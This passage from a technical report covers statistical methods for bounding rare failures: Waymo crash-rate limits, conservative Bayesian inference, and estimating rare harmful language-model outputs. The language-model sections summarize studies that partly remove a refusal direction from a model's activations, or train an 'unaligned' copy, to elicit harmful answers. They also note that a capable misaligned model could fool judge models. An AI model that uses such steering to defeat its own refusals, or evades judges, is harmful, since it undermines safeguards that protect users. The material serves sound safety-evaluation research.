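The 275 million miles must also be free of deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, found no fatal crash among the federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, according to Carrier Management (2026). The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, several times the human death rate.

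A wider category of crash gives a tighter upper limit on the fatal crash rate. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than its human benchmark (a 95% reduction), which implies that about three occurred in 271.3 million miles. The exact 95% upper limit for three events is 7.75 divided by the mileage, or 2.9 per 100 million miles, compared with about 21 for the benchmark. The category is an outer set that contains every fatal crash, so the same limit applies to the fatal crash rate. This limit is still 2.7 times the human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, although that rate covers all American roads and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved.

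Evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger:

| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% |
| Waymo | 271 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| Waymo | 271 million | Crashes with an airbag deployment | 82% |

The newsletter Understanding AI reported a similar result a year earlier, when Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in 96 million miles, compared with 159 expected of human drivers. An insurance study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

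These reductions can't be assumed to hold for deaths, which may have different causes, or in other places. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction in the study by Teoh and colleagues ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, on a small sample. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have almost four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so moving between cities changes the environment distribution considerably.

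### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/n rule doesn't account for what engineers knew before road testing. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but it needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. With few or no failures, the answer depends strongly on details of the prior that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Strigini, Zhao, Littlewood and others, requires only the beliefs that assessors can defend. It then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

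Xingyu Zhao (not the Zhao of the Michigan studies), Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to automated vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Their assessor believes with probability θ that the rate of fatal events per mile is at most a goal g, and wants to claim that it is at most a less demanding bound b. After n miles without a fatal event, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each possible rate x by (1 − x)ⁿ, or about exp(−nx).

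The least favourable prior puts all of the weight θ exactly at g, because a lower rate would explain the clean record better and so strengthen the case for safety. It puts the remaining weight just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then

θ exp(−ng) / [θ exp(−ng) + (1 − θ) exp(−nb)],

and it reaches 95% when

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (b − g).

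In their example, b is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and g is a hundredth of it:

| Prior belief that the goal is met | Fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence in the human rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An even prior belief gives nearly the same answer as Kalra and Paddock's. The last row shows how much the prior matters, since an assessor who is already 95% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs no miles to claim that it is as safe as one. Strigini, in a message that Jones quotes, likewise says that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence before it. He recalls that he and Littlewood found the same for airliners in 1993. For a claimed accident probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limited operation before certification added almost nothing to what engineers had already claimed.

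Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior belief could come from simulation, or from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A simulated upper bound, converted to a rate per mile, can serve as g. Then θ is the probability that p, the simulator and any monotonicity assumption are good enough for the bound to hold on the road. If the tester can defend a θ of 90%, the required distance is the 69 million miles. But driving can never confirm the simulated bound itself. As the claim b approaches g, the required mileage grows without limit, because the remaining 10% of the prior could lie just above g, where no amount of driving would distinguish it from g.

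With θ at 90%, a single fatal accident raises the mileage that conservative Bayesian inference requires for the human-rate claim from 69 million to 1.56 billion. The exact classical limit requires 435 million. The conservative figure is so high because the least favourable prior moves the weight θ to the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible, 10⁻¹⁵ in the example, and a car that safe would almost never have had the accident. If the lowest possible rate were 10⁻¹² instead, the requirement would be about 920 million miles, so the assessor needs to justify this assumption even though it looks harmless.

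The worst-case prior also depends on the claim being assessed. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for the expected failure rate gives over-optimistic answers when used for a confidence limit, and vice versa. Their model assumes that failures in different miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the approach to cases where one failure makes the next more or less likely.

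### Checking a simulated bound against the road

To compare a simulated bound with field data, the tester has to convert failures per run into failures per mile. Suppose simulation gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁸ crashes per closing lane change. In the Michigan study, one such encounter occurred every 7.6 miles, and at that rate 271.3 million miles contain about 36 million. If the bound is right, the expected number of crashes is at most 0.36. The probability of three or more is then at most 0.6%, so that many crashes would be strong evidence against the bound. No crashes at all would give an upper limit of 8.4 × 10⁻⁸, about eight times the simulated bound. Field data on this scale can therefore show that a bound is a hundred times too low, but they can't confirm that a bound is correct.

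Outcomes that occur more often allow a more precise test. Waymo's figures imply about 80 crashes with an airbag deployment, enough to estimate their rate to within about 11%. If the simulator predicts half as many, something is wrong with p or with the simulated vehicle. A match would support the model for crashes of this frequency, but estimates for much rarer crashes would still depend on extrapolation.

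The tester can also compare the mix of crash types. Rear-end collisions make up about 48% of the injury crashes in Waymo's data but only about 17% in the human benchmark, and a realistic simulation should reproduce this difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares crash types in this way for every company that files federal reports. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Comparing crash types doesn't require mileage, but it doesn't measure how often crashes happen.

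Disengagements, in which control passes from the software to a human driver, are another common event in supervised testing. Zhao and colleagues warn against using their rate as a measure of safety. Drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily or miss a danger, and they may become less attentive as the software improves.

### After a software update

An update can change the failure set, so miles driven with the old software are only indirect evidence about the new version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same software version, and calls for some road testing of each version. If a version drives 20 million miles without a fatal crash before the next update, those miles alone give an upper limit of 15 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human death rate.

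Waymo's published figures mostly combine all software versions, since separating them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. The combined rate is an average weighted by mileage, so if the newest version has driven a tenth of the miles, it could be several times as dangerous as the average without raising that rate much. Waymo evaluates each release beforehand with other methods, rather than using the combined figures to approve it, and later uses the road data to check that process.

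A long trend of improvement does not close the gap either. Zhao and colleagues point out that reliability can rise over many updates and still fall at the latest one, and a forecast based on the trend would not reflect the drop until the next failures occurred.

They also calculate how much the old version's mileage counts toward a new version when the assessor is fairly sure that the new one is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles required under the assessor's 90% prior belief. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million fatality-free miles of its own, and at 80% their formula gives about 177 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's because the assessor has no separate prior belief about the new version, only the weaker belief that it is at least as safe as the old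 one. The same calculation applies when unchanged software moves to a new city.

Records of how other road users behave lose less of their value after a software update. The tester can keep the fleet's recorded cut-ins and braking manoeuvres, which provide the evidence for p, and build a new outer set from new simulator runs. This works as long as the new software doesn't change how the traffic around the car behaves. For example, more drivers may cut in if the car keeps longer gaps.

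## Rare harmful outputs of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from these probabilities. A model can therefore refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the software always picked the most probable token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the software drew 10,000 answers to each.

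### Which probability

The tester first has to decide what is random. Let Q(x) be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to prompt x.

- If the prompt is fixed, μ is Q(x), and p is the model's own distribution over outputs. The tester can compute p exactly for any output, so the error in p that can ruin a driving estimate does not arise.
- If the software always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the output. Then μ is the share of prompts that lead to a harmful output, and the tester has to assume a distribution of prompts.
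- If both vary, μ is the average of Q(x) over the assumed distribution of prompts.

A bound on Q(x) for one prompt gives little information about Q for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For the model Phi-4, they estimated Q at 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes and at 0.19 for one rewording of it. If one user in a thousand chose that rewording, the average over users would be at least 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, about 200 times the estimate for the original question. Users who want a harmful answer also choose their wording deliberately, so a distribution of ordinary prompts does not represent theirs.

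### Importance sampling over whole outputs

For a fixed prompt, the proposal q is a second language model that writes harmful answers more often. The weight of an output with tokens y₁, …, y_T is a product of ratios, one for each token:

L(y) = p(y₁)/q(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁)/q(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})/q(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Small differences between the two models multiply with each token. Suppose the ratio at each step has mean 1 and variance 0.1 under q, regardless of the earlier tokens. The mean of L² for an output of T tokens is then 1.1ᵀ, which is 2.6 for 10 tokens, 117 for 50 and 5 × 10²⁰ for 500. The mean of L is always 1, so with 500 tokens nearly every output has a tiny weight and a few extremely rare outputs have enormous weights.

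Long outputs do not make this inevitable, because only the weights of harmful outputs enter the estimate. Under the perfect proposal these weights all equal μ, however long the outputs are. If a share r of the proposal's outputs is harmful, and D is the variance of their weights divided by the squared mean, the variance ratio is

(1 − r + D)/r.

The tester therefore wants a large r and a small D. Pushing a model towards harmful answers raises r, but it can also raise D by favouring a few kinds over the rest.

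Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution by steering the model. They find a direction in its internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove that direction during generation, which makes the model less likely to refuse. They can also mix the steered and original models' probabilities at each token, or use the steered model only for the opening and the original for the rest. They choose the settings with a version of the cross-entropy method.

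Mixing the two models equally at every token keeps each ratio at or below 2, but an output's weight is the product of these ratios and can still reach 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, over 50 tokens. If the steered model is mixed in for only the first five tokens, all later ratios are 1 and the weight cannot exceed 32. Even then, the empirical Bernstein upper limit on the failure probability from 1,000 outputs cannot fall below 0.28. Choosing one of the two models at random to write each whole output would lower the maximum weight to 2, but this is the defensive mixture already described, and naive sampling gives a tighter limit for very rare failures.

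With 1,000 steered outputs per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary outputs. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The comparison leaves out requests with no harmful answers among the ordinary outputs, so it does not test the smallest estimates. One such estimate, for Phi-4, was 5.0 × 10⁻¹², whereas from 10,000 harmless answers one could conclude only that Q is below 3 × 10⁻⁴. The method gives no upper bound, and a typical estimate is again too low if the original model has a way of answering harmfully that the steered model rarely uses.

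### Iterative unalignment

Steering requires examples of the harmful behaviour, which may be unavailable when the behaviour is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this by training a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current copy.
2. Score them with a surrogate, a smooth function that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is the appearance of a certain token, the surrogate is that token's average log probability over all steps.
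3. Subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, and change the copy's parameters to increase the result. The penalty adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at every step.
4. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights have become too uneven, as measured by the effective sample size, and relax it otherwise.

In the main tests, training took 300 rounds, or 38,400 outputs. Yang and colleagues then froze the copy and estimated μ from fresh outputs.

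The tests covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2. In 246 of them, a given token appears within the 10, 30 or 50 tokens that follow a prompt such as "Once upon a time". The others require several tokens or a high score from a simple profanity classifier. Few of these events are harmful, but the probability of most can be estimated accurately by another method. At each step of an ordinary output, the tester records the probability that the target token comes next, and adds up these probabilities until the token appears. The average of this sum over outputs is μ, and even outputs without the token contribute to it. The rarest 50-token event had μ = 4.0 × 10⁻⁹, with a reported relative error of 0.74% using 1,024,000 outputs.

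For the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 128 outputs typically gave an estimate within a factor of 15 of the reference value in 95% of repetitions. For 50-token outputs with μ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 outputs to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, compared with 92 million for naive Monte Carlo. Including training, it was about 950 times as efficient. The gains were much smaller for combinations of tokens. For three tokens in any order, the method was at best 11 times as efficient as naive sampling, including training, and for the most common combination, with μ = 0.66%, it was about 150 times less efficient.

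Naive sampling in this comparison uses about 3/μ outputs, enough for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. Those outputs would also give a valid upper confidence limit, about 2.6μ if the event occurred the expected three times, whereas iterative unalignment gives only an estimate. Yang and colleagues could measure the factor of 15 only where they had a reference value, so it is not a safety margin for other events.

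They also compared their method with one by Dorman and colleagues, which changes outputs step by step in a Markov chain and had a somewhat larger computing budget:

| Target token | Reference μ | Proposal outputs containing it | Iterative unalignment: estimate/μ | Markov chain: estimate/μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 62% | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 17% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 31% | 1.36 | 0 |
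| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 35% | 0.79 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 26% | 0.89 | 0 |

The Markov chain estimated zero when it never reached the event, and Yang and colleagues note that such chains can still pass the usual convergence check. Their own estimates are unbiased and fall on both sides of μ in this example. In another of their examples, with μ near 10⁻¹⁰, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet they showed the largest improvement over naive Monte Carlo in mean squared error. Mean squared error is a poor guide for events this rare, because an estimator that always returned zero would have a squared relative error of 1, while naive Monte Carlo with 128 outputs has an average of about 78 million. Yang and colleagues therefore measure error in orders of magnitude and count a zero as an infinite error.

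They explicitly discuss event sequences that the proposal under-covers, meaning it produces them too rarely compared with the original model. As with a region missed by the cross-entropy method, the effective sample size can look adequate even when such sequences dominate the variance. The penalty cannot recover a kind of failure that the surrogate neglects, because it only limits how strongly the copy concentrates on the failures it has found. In a small test, they trained a copy to produce the token "connect" and used it to estimate the probabilities of other events. The error grew both when they widened the event to include outputs without that token and when they narrowed it by requiring more tokens.

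### Extrapolating from common cases

Earlier work tried to avoid searching for rare failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a given token would be the most probable next one after a random prompt. Their importance sampling methods search for prompts that produce the token, and are likely to return zero if such prompts are hard to find. Their alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses the activations just before the model computes its token scores. It splits each activation vector into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. A thousand prompts give a million artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of these for which the target token is the most probable.

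The calculation treats the two parts as independent, though the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose the token wins exactly when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme for one prompt in 10,000. The method then estimates μ at about 10⁻⁸. The true μ is 10⁻⁴ if the parts are always extreme together and zero if they never are, so the method can underestimate or overestimate it.

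Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested existing methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs. They used three small models and tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference values came from 4.3 billion random prompts, so the rarest tokens were the model's top choice only about four times. Importance sampling often returned zero, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their own method, which applies multilevel splitting to a fitted distribution of activations, was less biased, but its estimates varied more. Some were far too low because the tails of the fitted distribution were wrong.

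The ranking of the methods depended on how errors were scored. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did best under the Itakura–Saito loss, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Under a roughly symmetric score, the new method did best or tied. A tendency to overestimate is useful in a cautious audit, but it was observed only for these tokens and models. The method does not guarantee that its mean is at least μ, so it is not an upper-bound estimator.

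*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates over prompts instead. It applies extreme value theory to the values of Q(x) for a limited set of prompts to forecast the largest value among the many more prompts that a deployed model will receive. According to Angell and colleagues, the paper replaced Q(x) with the probability of one fixed harmful answer because sampling took too much computation. That probability is a lower bound on Q(x), like an inner set, and is too low whenever other harmful answers are possible. The fitted tail can be too high or too low, and the paper leaves uncertainty estimates and tests of the fit to later work, so its forecasts are not upper bounds either.

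Angell and colleagues repeated the exercise with their own estimates of Q(x). They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to predict the highest risks in the other 70%, and reported that the predictions were accurate. But the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups, which made the task easier than predicting risk for new requests. Without an assumption about the tail, one can conclude very little from the data. If none of about 2,300 test prompts had a Q above some level, up to 0.13% of all prompts still could, and at that rate 5,400 new prompts would almost certainly include one.

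### Looking for an outer set of texts

Deep-PrAE relies on monotonicity to infer from one safe run that other inputs are also safe, but text has no natural order. Adding a sentence to a harmless answer can make it harmful, and adding another that retracts the harmful part can make it harmless again. Knowing that one output is safe therefore doesn't establish whether any other is, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs, too many to check individually.

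An agent's actions are a better starting point than prose. Yang and colleagues consider an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. They suggest training the proposal on the delete command alone, since the full failure cannot happen without it. If every such failure includes a delete command, the runs that include one also form an outer set, and their probability is at least μ, however the agent reaches that point. The surrounding software has to guarantee that every such failure includes a delete command. If the agent can also delete data by running a script with an innocuous name, the set no longer contains every failure.

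When particular tokens define the outer set, the tester may not need a proposal. The reference calculation for the 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ event had a variance ratio of about 56, so 5,600 ordinary outputs would give a relative error of 10%, while naive counting needs 25 billion for the same error. A confidence limit is harder to get because a rare opening might make the token almost certain, and 1,024,000 outputs can rule out such openings only if their probability is above about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

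Harmful prose has no comparable list of necessary tokens, because a model can paraphrase or translate it. The closest substitute may be a classifier tuned to flag nearly everything harmful, even at the cost of many false alarms. Let A be the set of outputs it flags and m its miss rate, the share of harmful outputs that it does not flag. The flagged harmful outputs have probability (1 − m)μ, which cannot exceed P(A), so

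μ ≤ P(A)/(1 − m).

The classifier can be quite poor, since missing half of all harmful outputs only doubles the bound. But m has to be the miss rate for the harmful outputs that the model produces under p. If a classifier catches all of 300 collected examples, its miss rate on examples of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence. But if the collection contains only openly harmful answers, which make up a tenth of μ, and the classifier misses all other harmful answers, the true m is 90%. If half of the classifier's flags are also false alarms, P(A) is 0.2μ, and a bound calculated with m = 1% is only about a fifth of μ.

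If a steered or retrained model misses some kinds of failure, its harmful outputs have the same weakness, even after weighting. The examples also need correct labels. Angell and colleagues use language models as judges to label outputs. They acknowledge that these judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could write harmful outputs that the judges fail to recognise.

P(A) can also be hard to estimate. Deep-PrAE uses a solver to find all the dominating points of its learned set, but no comparable search exists for the outputs that a text classifier flags. If flagged outputs are rare, an importance sampling estimate of P(A) can be far too low. If they are common, naive sampling works but the bound is loose. For a classifier that flags one output in a thousand, sampling 100,000 outputs would give an upper limit on P(A) of about 1.2 × 10⁻³.

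Reviewing the flagged outputs can tighten this bound. If the model generates 300 million outputs and none of the 300,000 flagged ones is harmful, the probability that an output is both flagged and harmful is below about 10⁻⁸. A miss rate m of at most 50% would then put μ below 2 × 10⁻⁸. The classifier reduces the number of outputs the tester reviews by a factor of a thousand, but the model still has to generate all 300 million. Checking the miss rate on ordinarily sampled outputs is harder still. If μ is 10⁻⁸, an average of one output in a hundred million is harmful, and showing that m is at most 50% takes at least five harmful outputs, all flagged.
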